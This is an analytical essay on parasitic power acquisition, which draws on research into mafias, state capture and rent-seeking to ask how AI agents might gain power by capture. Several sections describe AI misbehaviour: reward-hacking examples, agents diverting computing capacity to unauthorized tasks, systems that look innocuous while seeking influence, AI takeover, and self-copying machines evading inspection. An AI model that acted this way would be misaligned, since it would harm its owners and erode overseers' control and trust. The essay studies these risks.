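# Parasitic power acquisition by AI: gaining power through capture rather than production

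## Background: organized crime, state capture and AI agents

Parasitic power acquisition means gaining power by taking control of what others have made and weakening anyone who could stop it. A bakery chain that opens new shops with the money it earns from selling bread grows by production, because it gains resources by making something that others willingly pay for. A gang that demands a monthly payment from every bakery in the district, and breaks the windows of those that refuse, grows by capture. The gang makes no bread itself and needs the bakers to stay in business. The bakers are its host, meaning the people, firms, states or computer systems whose output a capturing agent lives on. If the gang also pays a police inspector to lose complaints, and frightens the bakers out of complaining together, it can end up running the district.

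An AI system could in principle gain power through production or capture. It might earn money by writing software or designing drugs, or it might use threats, bribes and deceit to take money, accounts and offices that people already hold. Most of the evidence about capture, and most of the vocabulary for describing it, comes from human groups, especially mafias and business owners who bought laws.

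### Rent and organized crime

Economists use the word rent for income above what it takes to keep a resource or a worker in its present use. A docker who would stay in the job for $30 an hour, but earns $50 because a closed hiring list keeps others out, collects $20 an hour in rent. Rent doesn't prove wrongdoing, since a singer with a rare voice earns it too. But it attracts people who want to take it, because its owner can lose part of it and still keep working. People can also gain rent through capture. After the Soviet bloc broke up, some firms and individuals paid officials to draft property law and regulations in their favour. The oligarchs were the best-known winners. Hellman and Kaufmann, in *State Capture in Transition*, describe how such advantages could lock in rents for the long term, "in many cases of staggering proportions".

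Organized crime has no agreed definition, and Reuter and Tonry (2020), in *Organized Crime*, do not expect one. Most attempts distinguish it from ordinary theft by the circumstances surrounding the theft. A burglar takes a television and tries to avoid the owner, while an organized group returns to its victims, threatens those who might resist, and has allies in public office. The criminologist James Finckenauer's list of characteristics, as summarized by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, includes continuity, violence or the threat of it, corruption, hierarchy, restricted membership and the use of legitimate businesses. These characteristics reinforce one another. People take a threat more seriously when they expect the person making it to return, and an arrangement with the police makes his return more likely.

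Reuter and Tonry trace the American Cosa Nostra's influence through much of the twentieth century partly to its long accommodations with urban political machines, the party organizations that ran many large cities. It also had lasting connections with labour unions. Its power shrank when federal prosecutors pursued it relentlessly, in the same decades that the machines broke down and the unions weakened.

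In *Production, Trade and Governance*, the sociologist Varese (2025) rejects longevity and elaborate structure as tests of organized crime. He argues that criminal groups take too many forms for structure to define them, and that a group's structure follows from what it does. He instead sorts organized crime by activity, into illegal production, illegal trade and illegal governance. One of his cases involves producers and traders of counterfeit medicine, neither of whom tried to rule a territory or a market. A plant in Tianjin, China, made about 200,000 boxes in five days under a clear chain of command. The British and French traders who moved the pills to Europe worked through a loose network of temporary alliances, and their sales in Britain brought in about £7 million in seven months.

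Varese's categories also show that crime and capture are different. Writers in China who sell banned erotic novels online are criminals under Chinese law, but they make their living by production, since their readers pay willingly. And capture can be legal, as the history of state capture shows. The category closest to capture is governance, the unlawful regulation and control of what other people make and trade.

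### Mafias and protection rackets

A mafia is a type of organized crime group that governs a market or neighbourhood by selling or imposing protection. In *Measuring the scope and scale of Mafia style crimes*, Sergi (2023) proposes to define mafia-style crime as organized extortion (obtaining payment or obedience by threatening harm) and protection racketeering. Reuter and Tonry reserve the word "mafia" for large, enduring organizations with several functions, such as the Japanese yakuza, the Chinese triads and the Sicilian Cosa Nostra, which they say exist in only a few countries and are in sharp decline. Varese notes that such groups tend to appear when markets expand suddenly and the state regulates them poorly, as in nineteenth-century Sicily and in Russia in the 1990s.

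He also describes one at an early stage, drawing on fieldwork in Félix-Pyat, a neighbourhood of Marseille. After the older men who controlled the local drug trade went to prison, a group of youths took over. In 2019 they kidnapped and tortured a runaway who had tried to sell drugs there independently. By 2023 they had written residents a letter that apologized for past misunderstandings, promised to look after the area and threatened anyone who went to the police. Many residents liked the letter. Soon afterwards young men in the gang's outfits were cleaning the streets, and the group stepped in to calm a brawl between two families.

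A mafia's usual instrument is the protection racket, in which people make regular payments for protection to a seller who is often also a source of the danger. *What is organized crime?* (Marini 2026) emphasizes the implicit threat of retaliation. In Sicily the payment is called the *pizzo*, and Cosa Nostra has collected it from shops and building firms for generations. Estimates of Italian mafia revenues suggest a massive tax on business in Sicily and the south. Reuter and Tonry distrust all such estimates because the groups hide their finances and nobody knows what Sicily would look like without Cosa Nostra.

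Some of those who pay mafias receive services in return. *How Mafias Migrate* lists several, including recovering loans, settling disputes, removing competitors and intimidating workers on behalf of employers. John Landesco, who studied organized crime in Chicago in the 1920s, was the first to point out that mafia groups also enforced cartel agreements, in which rival businesses agree not to compete. The sociologist Diego Gambetta used this observation as the basis for his theory that the mafia sells private protection.

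Scholars have stressed how closely organized crime resembles government. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly, quoted in *Organised Crime, State, and the Legitimate Monopoly of Violence*, called war making and state making "quintessential protection rackets with the advantage of legitimacy". Varese likewise puts states and mafias in one category, with legality as the key difference. If they are right, regular payment under threat cannot by itself make a taker parasitic, and a workable definition must depend partly on what the payers receive.

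### State capture

A mafia bribes police officers so that they won't enforce existing law. State capture goes further, because private actors use illicit or opaque means to shape laws, rules or public bodies to their own advantage. Hellman and Kaufmann, who developed the concept with Geraint Jones around 2000, distinguished it from administrative corruption, in which someone pays to bend the application of a rule. The distinction doesn't depend on the size of the bribe or the rank of the official. A driver who bribes a traffic officer to avoid a fine and a large firm that buys an exemption from a regulation both commit administrative corruption, while a firm that pays legislators to write the regulation its way commits state capture.

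The best-known recent case is from South Africa, where a judicial commission investigated allegations that the Guptas, a family of businessmen close to President Jacob Zuma, had gained improper influence over the state. In *State Capture Matters*, Kaufmann (2024) notes that the commission treated the allegations as state capture rather than ordinary corruption. He also finds elements of state capture in Brazil's Lava Jato scandal, which involved the construction company Odebrecht and the national oil company Petrobras.

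Kaufmann points out that state capture may break no law, because the captor helped write the law. This makes it harder to punish than extortion, which remains a crime however often it succeeds. Kaufmann also traces how the definition of a captor has widened. Early researchers studied capture by powerful firms and tested the idea with surveys of company managers across the former Soviet bloc. Political scientists later extended the term to politicians and parties that capture the state from inside, so the captor no longer has to be a private company.

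### AI agents and misaligned AI

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, accounts or other systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent works with little or no human oversight and may delegate tasks to other agents. In an example from *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a chatbot can name the best train from Paris to London, while an agent books the ticket. Developers released many more agents in 2025 than before, with more autonomy, and the growth continued into 2026.

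AI agents can already spend money and hire people. Krook points out that an agent given a user's card details and passwords can hire workers through platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork by messaging them, filling in the forms and paying at the end. A site called RentAHuman was set up for agents to hire people. In February 2026 an agent advertised there for someone to stand at the door of a club in Barcelona at 19:30 with a cold Pepsi for its user. The site is opaque and some users call it a scam, so it is better evidence that the arrangement is technically possible than that a large market exists. Developers also build teams of agents with different specialities, and Krook considers what happens when such a team also hires people. Responsibility is then divided among so many parties that it may be impossible to hold any of them legally accountable.

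The usual measure of how long a task AI agents can manage is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the time people need to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's update of November 2026 shows some abilities still growing exponentially, that is, multiplying by the same factor over each equal period. However, equal multiples may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found the step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

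In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. When METR had models design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. METR (2026) also examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found a substantial improvement on checkable tasks, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested six models on the group's own office tasks, and none reached the standard the group expects of an employee.

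This unevenness probably matters for capture. Breaking into an account has a clear test of success. Guessing which officials would take a bribe and which would report the offer is closer to the kind of judgment at which the models remain weak.

Misaligned AI is AI that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use a wider definition that covers any propensity to use capabilities in conflict with human intentions, values or norms. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects small examples from experiments. One agent, rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low, learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare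 the difficulty to a well-known problem with contracts in economics, because neither a contract nor the reward a designer uses to train a system can cover every situation.

Neither the tomato agent nor the key collector sought power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* therefore grants that some misalignment would be unsurprising, but holds that an argument for human disempowerment needs much stronger misalignment. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) considers an intermediate case, agents that support themselves financially, and warns that one seeking steady revenue may drift into illegal markets because they pay better. By contrast, an agent that extorts money on its user's orders does what the user intended, and the user is at fault.

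### Where the ideas come from

The oldest strand of this research is the economics of conflict and crime, which treats taking from others as an activity with costs and returns like any other. Varese dates the modern study of criminal governance to essays by the economic historian Frederic Lane in 1958 and the economist Thomas Schelling in 1967 and 1971. Mancur Olson's work on bandits and rulers followed in 1993, as did Gambetta's book on the Sicilian mafia, which turned the theory into a programme of field research.

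Research on state capture has separate origins. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that an industry commonly acquires the regulation that governs it and has it run for its own benefit. Kaufmann came to the subject through his experience as head of the World Bank's first mission to independent Ukraine. When he went to a ministry to ask for office space, a senior official handed him a paper committing him to pay tens of thousands of dollars into a private account in Vienna. He walked out, complained to the prime minister's office, and began to survey firms about bribes.

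Researchers have only recently applied these ideas to AI. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, urges criminologists to stop treating AI only as a tool and to study how AI agents interact. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies models of predatory rulers to a superintelligence that takes from others, and notes that economists have written little about existential risk from AI. Krook focuses on criminal liability, and Hadfield and Koh focus mainly on markets and firms.

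The full model of an AI that extracts value, infiltrates enforcement and keeps its opponents divided is a synthesis of these literatures. It is not an established theory, and none of the works named here sets it out in full. Decades of trials, wiretaps and surveys support the claims about mafias and captured states, but extending those claims to AI agents relies on analogy and a handful of mostly theoretical papers. Campedelli leaves open whether theories of crime developed for humans will explain the behavior of machines.

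## What makes a gain in power parasitic

A person, a gang, a firm or an AI system gains power parasitically when its gain meets three conditions:

- growth: its control over resources or decisions increases;
- source: the increase comes from what others made or hold;
- absence: those others would be better off if the taker vanished.

Parts of this definition have precedents, though no single work supplies all of it. *Predator or prey?* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2003) models "parasitic enterprises" that feed on the profits of productive firms. A related paper by Mehlum and colleagues puts violent bandits, mafia bosses, organized middlemen and political insiders in one class. The absence condition resembles a rule that the philosopher David Gauthier proposed in 1986.

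Without the growth condition, the definition would cover a lodger who eats a family's food for years but never gains a say in the household, because the family would be better off without the lodger. Without the source condition, it would cover any successful competitor, such as a baker whose better oven draws customers away from the shop next door. The neighbour would be glad to see the baker vanish, but the baker's money comes from people who pay willingly for the bread. Without the absence condition, it would cover a pension fund, which controls more and more money that other people earned, even though the savers would be worse off if the fund had never existed.

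Lehning (1990) explains in *Right constraints?* that Gauthier's rule forbids a person to better their own situation through dealings that worsen someone else's, compared with what the other could have expected if the first person had been absent. Gauthier also distinguished worsening someone's situation from failing to improve it. On that view, an AI system that grows rich from its own work and gives nothing to the poor is not a parasite on them.

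A gain in power should be judged against a world in which the taker never arrived, not one in which it suddenly vanished. Suppose a hospital dismissed its clerks ten years ago and an AI system has kept its records since. If the system disappeared overnight, there would be chaos, but only because the clerks are gone. Similarly, if a gang drove the police out of a district and then disappeared, the district would be left exposed. The taker created the dependence that causes this harm, so the harm should not count in its favour. If the taker had never arrived, the clerks and the police would still be at work.

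John Rawls rejected such comparisons. According to Lehning, he saw no sense in estimating how much better off people are than they would have been outside society. This objection is weak in the case of a gang that arrived last year, since the bakers remember life before it. It is much stronger in the case of an AI system that a whole economy depends on, because nobody could say with confidence what that economy would look like without it.

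The definition also has to specify a host. A mafia that enforces a price agreement among builders helps the builders and harms their customers, so it is parasitic only on the customers.

### Baumol's three kinds of entrepreneurship

The economist William Baumol drew a similar distinction in *Entrepreneurship* (1990), which defined entrepreneurs as people who find ingenious ways to add to their own wealth, power and prestige. That definition doesn't require them to be useful, and Baumol wrote that an entrepreneur may even lead a "parasitical existence" that damages the economy. *Is Productive Entrepreneurship Getting Scarcer?* (Minniti, Naudé and Stam, 2023) describes the three resulting types. Productive entrepreneurship adds to the economy's output or to its capacity to produce. Unproductive entrepreneurship, such as seeking legal privileges, only moves wealth from one owner to another.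 Destructive entrepreneurship also moves wealth, but leaves society poorer overall, as war and slavery do.

Baumol's main claim is that societies differ less in how many enterprising people they have than in what those people do. The "rules of the game", meaning the wealth and prestige a society attaches to each activity, influence which activities they choose. In ancient Rome a man of rank could honourably grow rich from land, moneylending and public office, while trade carried a stigma and fell largely to former slaves. Cicero, who had a reputation as an honest governor, came home from his term in Cilicia with 2.2 million sesterces, more than three times the yearly income he had once described as enough for a life of luxury. In imperial China the best rewards went to those who passed the examinations for office, and officials then recovered the cost of their studies from the people they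 governed.

Medieval barons fought inventively for land and treasure. For example, builders replaced square castle towers with round ones, which attackers could not bring down by digging under the corners. By the end of the eleventh century, towns had won protection from arbitrary taxation and confiscation, the church and later the kings had begun to restrain private war, and water mills had become common in France and southern England. Baumol draws all of this history from historians and offers it as suggestive rather than conclusive.

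Entrepreneurs can also evade or change institutions, as Minniti and colleagues discuss, which complicates the claim that institutions decide where talent goes. State capture is an extreme case, in which the people the rules should steer are writing them. AI differs further from Baumol's account, because he held people's aims fixed and let the rules vary, whereas AI developers also partly shape their systems' aims.

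Baumol's typology is based on the effect on the whole economy and the absence condition only on the effect on the host, so they can give different answers. Baumol accepts that when kings granted land to favourites, the new owner sometimes farmed it better than the old one. Output then rose, but the person who lost the land was worse off. The absence condition also avoids a long dispute about where unproductive activity becomes destructive, because both leave the host with less. Some economists would merge the two types. Minniti and colleagues give the example of American banks, whose influence over their regulators looked like only a transfer until it helped to cause the financial crisis of 2008.

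### Protection, monopoly and lobbying

A mafia that protects its customers is harder to classify than one that only threatens them. Mehlum and colleagues distinguish extortion from payment for defence against other gangs. In their model, a firm can always defend itself at a known cost, for example $200 a month, so a gang demands exactly that amount. If there are more gangs than firms, removing one gang saves the firm nothing, because another takes its place at the same price, but removing all of them saves it $200 a month. Each gang therefore looks harmless when judged alone, even though the gangs together are parasitic. It is better to judge them together, since they are the source of the danger.

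The answer changes if the danger comes from someone other than the group selling protection. In a district that the police never entered, burglars might cost each shop $500 a month and a mafia might stop them for $200. The shopkeepers would be better off with the mafia, so it would not be parasitic on them, even if it beat those who refused to pay. It would still be criminal, and people might have other good reasons to want it gone. Real cases usually stay unclear because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, a point Reuter and Tonry made about Sicily without Cosa Nostra.

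Monopolies often mix production and capture. In what Baumol calls the least clear part of his story, the Cistercian monks were productive when they improved water mills and built many new ones. But once a mill was standing, they also engaged in capture by going to court to have the neighbours banned from using animal-driven mills. If the monks' flour was cheap enough, the neighbours gained from the monks' arrival despite the ban, but they would have gained more from the mill alone. It therefore makes sense to apply the absence condition to single practices as well as to the whole agent, since the monks could be productive on balance and still have one parasitic practice.

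A royal monopoly over a trade that others already carried on is a simpler case, because the holder has added nothing. A patent on a new invention also makes buyers pay more than they would under competition, but the product might not exist without the inventor.

Lobbyists seek changes in rules that bind everyone, and those changes can help or harm others. A firm that obtains a subsidy takes from taxpayers. But Minniti and colleagues describe Chinese entrepreneurs who lobbied for market reforms, and sometimes broke the law to show that a forbidden business could work. They acted for their own profit, and the reforms that followed in farming, finance and industry opened opportunities for other businesses. Most lobbying probably falls between these cases. Classifying it requires knowing what law would have passed without it, and the people affected may disagree about whether they gained.

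### The AI worker that skims a little

Suppose an AI agent does work worth $100,000 a year to a company and costs $20,000 to run. It also diverts $1,000 of computing time to a purpose of its own. The company is $79,000 better off than it would be with no agent, so the agent as a whole is not parasitic, but the diversion alone costs the company $1,000.

Economists study such cases as principal-agent problems. The principal delegates a task, and the agent carries it out, often unobserved. In moral hazard, the agent works less hard on the principal's project than it would on a project of its own. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) applies this old idea to AI. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends the analysis to teams in which one AI agent delegates to others. It uses the term agency loss for the gap between what the principal intended and what the system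 does. An agency rent is the extra income an agent can earn because the principal and rival agents can't see everything it knows and does.

A model by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements gives a mathematical account of diversion. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, assumes an AI agent with computing capacity *A*, of which it diverts an amount *b* to an unauthorized task. The agent chooses *b* to maximize

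*m* × Π(*A* − *b*) + *f*(*b*)

Here Π is the firm's profit, which depends on the capacity left for useful work, and *m* is the share of profit that people can expect to keep after a possible economy-wide loss. The function *f* is the agent's score on the unauthorized task, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. Each further unit of diversion adds less to the score, so the agent stops when the next unit would reduce expected profit by as much as it raises the score.

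Market prices restrain the agents in this model. When AI agents divert more, firms have less use for workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable at the margin, so the agents have a reason to divert less. But diversion also raises the risk of the economy-wide loss, which reduces profits but not the agents' scores. This second effect can be strong enough to create two stable outcomes, one with little diversion and one with a lot. With parameter values that Pinter obtained by asking leading AI models, only the low-diversion outcome exists. Those values are guesses, so they provide little evidence of how much real systems divert. Diversion in Pinter's model harms the owner but doesn't meet the growth condition, because the score the agents earn gives them no lasting control over anything.

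There is an older debate about whether small diversions could add up to power. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that training might produce systems that seek influence, because training keeps whatever performs well and such systems have reason to perform well. At first they would gain influence mostly by being useful and looking innocuous, perhaps by running profitable services or giving sensible advice. Once so many automated systems were in place that people could not recover if they failed together, the influence-seeking systems would have less reason to behave. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but thought it very plausible that it would do so by default.

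The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that research on agency gives no support for a catastrophe. Models in this research usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet the resulting rents are modest. Hanson expects rents to grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so people would gain from more capable AI even as they lose more to it in rents. He gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who must hire advisers, and thinks it far from obvious that the child does worse on average by choosing smarter ones.

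Christiano answered that ordinary rents would be enough, because the danger lies in what AI systems later do with the wealth and influence they accumulate. If a million copies of the agent in the example each kept $1,000 a year under common control, they would hold $1 billion after one year. Standard agency models do not cover what happens next, and they generally assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent and that someone will enforce the contract. Hanson's evidence therefore weighs against the idea that clever agents must take ruinous rents, but it bears much less on whether they could save up modest ones.

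The case of the worker that skims $1,000 is unclear because it depends on which other agents the company could hire. If an equally good agent would divert nothing, the $1,000 is a loss to capture. If every available agent diverts something, the $1,000 is closer to a cost of getting the work done. The definition classifies gains by how they come about, so it counts a useful system as productive even if that system will later act against its owners.

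### A price cartel of AI agents

Suppose that competing shops let AI agents set their prices, and the agents learn to keep prices high together. (How readily AI agents collude is a separate question for experiments.) Before the shops used agents, an item cost $10. The agents cut costs enough that competition would lower the price to $7, but they hold it at $9. Buyers pay $1 less than they did before the agents and $2 more than they would if the agents competed. At a cartel price of $11, they would be worse off than in either case. As with the monks' mill, the agents can be useful on balance even though their collusion harms buyers.

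A price cartel run by AI usually enriches the shops' owners without making the AI more powerful, because the extra money normally goes to the owners. That changes if the agents keep part of the proceeds or decide how to spend them. Joint control also does not always make things worse. In an extension of Pinter's model, one controller directs the AI agents of many firms. Total diversion can then rise or fall, because the controller considers both that diversion lowers its firms' wage bill and that it exposes them to the common loss.

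### Four neighbouring ideas

Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could lose control of society without any AI system trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people partly because they need people. Labour receives about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, firms that keep human staff lose to firms that don't. People then have less to spend, and a government that taxes AI profits depends less on its citizens.

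In this scenario AI gains power through production, so the source condition fails. The absence condition can fail too. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but their share of economic influence shrinks. Removing the AI would make them poorer, though someone who cares more about having a say than about income could still call them worse off with it. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs. They would then be better off without the AI, even though it paid for everything it took. Production can also lead to capture, as when companies use their AI profits to buy favourable laws.

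When people use AI they control to stage a coup, their gain in power may well be parasitic, but the AI is their instrument. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse. AI systems that obey one leader, openly or through secret loyalties, would remove that check. Forethought also considers a leader who unknowingly uses misaligned systems. These systems would help with the coup, but AI would gain power only when they later seized it for themselves.

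A sudden takeover by force can't be excluded so easily, because it can meet all three conditions. Hanson describes the version he used to debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a small, obscure AI improves itself very fast and takes over the world after one weekend. A mafia grows differently because it depends on its host. It needs the bakers to keep baking, and it has to gain power while police and courts still work. An AI that could defeat everyone at once, and run its own power stations and factories, would need no host. A parasitic AI might eventually reach that point, after which the comparison with mafias would no longer help.

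Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) uses "parasitic AI" in a different sense, to describe personas, the characters that a chatbot plays. After searching hundreds and possibly thousands of Reddit accounts, Lopez described users who came to believe that they had awakened a conscious being, then posted its manifestos and shared prompts that would bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. The pattern spread quickly from April 2025, and most cases involved OpenAI's ChatGPT 4o. Lopez calls the relationship parasitic when it harms the user. Most of the cases seemed to meet that standard, mainly because the personas reinforced false beliefs, though many seemed harmless.

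Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues in *Persona Parasitology* that the real parasite is the pattern of text that spreads, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A friendly persona can therefore belong to a harmful pattern. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* doubted the comparison to parasites altogether, and suggested that the users may have been trying to help what they believed were fellow sentient beings. Someone with good intentions can still be a host, since people also give willingly to frauds. The larger difference is that the personas mostly gained copies and attention, while a mafia gains money, territory and influence over officials.

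## When taking pays better than making

Whether anyone takes up capture depends partly on how much they can gain from it compared with production. The economist Jack Hirshleifer built a simple model of this choice in "The Paradox of Power" (1991). In *Theorizing about conflict*, he counted crime, lawsuits, strikes and the politics of redistribution as conflict, along with war. Fighting in his model can therefore be any use of resources to gain a larger share of what exists.

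### The paradox of power

Two sides start with fixed resources, such as hours of labour, and each divides its own between producing and fighting. Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, sets out Hirshleifer's equations and notes that all income falls into a common pool, which either side can capture. In the simplest version, each unit of productive effort adds one unit to the pool. Side 1's share of the pool is

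*F*₁ᵐ / (*F*₁ᵐ + *F*₂ᵐ)

Here *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the two sides' fighting efforts, and *m* measures how decisive fighting is. If side 1 puts in twice as much effort as side 2, its share is twice side 2's when *m* is 1 and four times side 2's when *m* is 2. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) explain in *Economics of Conflict* that luck matters less when *m* is high.

Peace can't last in this model. If one side spent nothing on fighting, the other could take the whole pool with a tiny effort. Each side instead fights up to the point where one more unit of effort gains as much from a larger share as it loses from a smaller pool. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares and *I* the size of the pool. An extra unit of fighting raises side 1's share by *m* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ / *F*₁, and multiplying by *I* gives the value of that gain. The same unit would otherwise have added one unit to the pool, of which side 1 would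 have received *p*₁. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

*F*₁ = *m* × *p*₂ × *I*

The same reasoning for side 2 gives *F*₂ = *m* × *p*₁ × *I*. If side 1 fought harder than side 2, it would have the larger share, but the two equations would then require it to fight less than side 2. So both sides must fight equally hard, and each takes half the pool.

When *m* is 1, each side's fighting effort, *F*, equals half the pool, and the pool is what remains of the total resources after both have fought. If the total is 100, then *F* = (100 − 2*F*) / 2, so each side fights with 25 and the pool is 50. This result doesn't depend on how the 100 was divided, as long as each side has at least 25. A side with 30 and a side with 70 each fight with 25, produce 5 and 45, and receive 25. Compared with peace, the richer side loses 45 and the poorer side loses only 5. Hirshleifer called this levelling the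 paradox of power. The poorer side devotes a larger share of its resources to fighting because fighting gives it a claim on a pool that the richer side mostly produces.

A side with less than 25 can't match its opponent, so it stops producing and puts everything into fighting. Suppose it has 10 and the other side has 90. The stronger side chooses *F* to maximize *F* / (10 + *F*) × (90 − *F*). The best choice is √(10 × 100) − 10, or about 21.6, which leaves a pool of about 68.4. The weaker side gets 10/31.6 of the pool, or about 32%, which comes to about 21.6. It produces nothing but ends with more than twice the 10 it could have produced in peace, while the other side falls from 90 to about 46.8.

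Being good at production can even be a handicap. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that the more productive side fights less, because it loses more output for each unit of resources it diverts to fighting. Suppose each side has 50 units of resources, but one makes four units of output from each unit of effort and the other makes one. With *m* at 1, their formulas give fighting efforts of about 20.8 units for the more productive side and 41.7 for the other. The less productive side then takes two-thirds of the total output, although it made only about 7%.

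Some of the evidence for the paradox comes from 24 laboratory experiments with 279 people, reported in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998). But Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of how fighting effort translates into success, so *m* was unknown for real conflicts. The basic model also covers only a single round, so it leaves out a taker that spares its victims so that it can return, such as Mancur Olson's stationary bandit.

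### When the weak side loses its advantage

A higher *m* hurts the weak side because it gives more weight to the stronger side's larger effort. The table shows the same contest between 10 and 90 at three values of *m*. In each case, the weak side puts all 10 into fighting.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Strong side's fighting | Total output | Weak side's share | Weak side's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
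| 1 | 21.6 | 68.4 | 32% | 21.6 |
| 2 | 22.4 | 67.6 | 17% | 11.2 |
| 3 | 20.8 | 69.2 | 10% | 6.9 |

When *m* is 3, the weak side ends up with less than the 10 it could have made in peace. It still fights, because if it produced instead, its opponent would take almost everything.

Secure property also removes the advantage. Suppose *m* is 1 and each side is certain to keep half of what it produces, so only the other half goes into the pool. The weak side's income falls from 21.6 to about 17.4. If nine-tenths is secure, it receives 11.5 and produces some output again. If everything is secure, fighting gains nothing and the weak side earns 10 by working. Total output rises at each step, from 68.4 to 100, because both sides fight less.

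Defenders may also have an advantage in the fighting itself. Garfinkel and Skaperdas model this advantage by giving one side's effort extra weight. If the strong side would win three-quarters of the pool when both fought equally hard, the weak side's income falls to about 14.3. A locked door gives a homeowner this kind of advantage over a burglar, and a payment system that requires two people to approve each transfer presumably works the same way.

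The equal split in the example of 30 and 70 also depends on using the simplest model of production. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that the split need not be equal when each side's work makes the other's more valuable. A taker can still gain even in such an economy.

### Economies with much or little taking

Hirshleifer's model has two sides, but in an economy many people can each choose between making and taking. Rent-seeking is effort spent on gaining rent instead of producing. In "Why Is Rent-Seeking So Costly to Growth?" (1993), Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued that rent-seeking can have increasing returns, so that over some range it becomes more attractive as more people do it. One reason is safety in numbers, since police can catch a lone looter more easily than one in a crowd. Another is that taking can reduce the rewards of making faster than it reduces its own.

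In a small example based on their model, a farmer can grow a cash crop worth $100, which thieves can steal, or a garden crop worth $40, which they can't. A thief can take at most $60. When there are no thieves, farming pays $100 and theft would pay $60, so nobody steals. When there are two thieves for every three farmers, each farmer loses $40 and keeps $60, the same as a thief earns. Beyond that point theft pays better, so more farmers turn to it until there are three thieves for every two farmers. Each farmer then loses $60, and everyone earns $40.

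The same land and the same people can therefore support an economy with no theft or one with a lot of theft. Everyone is poorer in the second, including the thieves, but nobody can gain by being the only one to change occupation. A police campaign would fail unless it cut the number of thieves below two for every three farmers, because theft would otherwise grow back.

It is harder to show how much rent-seeking costs real economies. In a companion paper, Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny found that countries with a higher proportion of engineering students grew faster, and those with a higher proportion of law students grew more slowly. This fits the theory, but law students are a crude measure of rent-seeking, and fast growth may attract students to engineering. *Rent-seeking drags economic growth*, which summarizes this research, also warns against exaggerating the scale of rent-seeking, citing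 evidence of "strikingly little money in US politics".

### Machines that copy themselves

Takers can also spread without anyone choosing to take, if they leave more copies of themselves than makers do. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model an economy in which machines make both consumer goods and new machines. Each machine's software contains a number, *h*. The first *h* units of the machine's output become new machines with the same software, and the rest becomes consumer goods. The efficient value of *h* is 1, because each machine then replaces itself and the rest of its output goes to consumers.

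Suppose an efficient machine makes three units, of which one is its replacement and two are goods. A small copying error produces a machine with an *h* of 1.1, which makes 1.1 machines and 1.9 units of goods. If its descendants receive the same electricity, they multiply by 1.1 each generation even without any aim of their own, and after 50 generations there are about 117 for each one at the start.

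Market prices can stop the spread if buyers understand the software perfectly. Buyers can then value machines with an *h* above 1 at zero, which leaves firms no reason to give them enough electricity to make extra copies. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, they pay the same price for all of them and the altered line grows. The supply of electricity is fixed, so each machine gets less as their number rises. In the only stable outcome, each machine has just enough electricity to replace itself, and people get nothing.

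Ely and Szentes's most surprising result is that very accurate inspection doesn't help. In their model, buyers see how many machines a seller's machine has made, with a small random error. Suppose the reading can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, the chance of an error falls steadily to zero as its size approaches 0.1, and buyers scrap every machine whose reading is too high to be normal. A machine that makes 1.01 copies then gets caught only 0.5% of the time, so its line still grows by a factor of at least 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, per generation. A smaller deviation brings a smaller gain in copies, but the risk of detection shrinks even faster.

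This result depends on how the errors are distributed. Ely and Szentes assume that the chance of an error falls smoothly to zero at the limit of the range. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, inspectors would catch the same machine 5% of the time, and its line would shrink by about 4% per generation if buyers scrapped everything they caught. Imperfect inspection with a hard limit on its errors could therefore contain small deviations. The theorem is better evidence that slight misalignment can evade market discipline than that it must.

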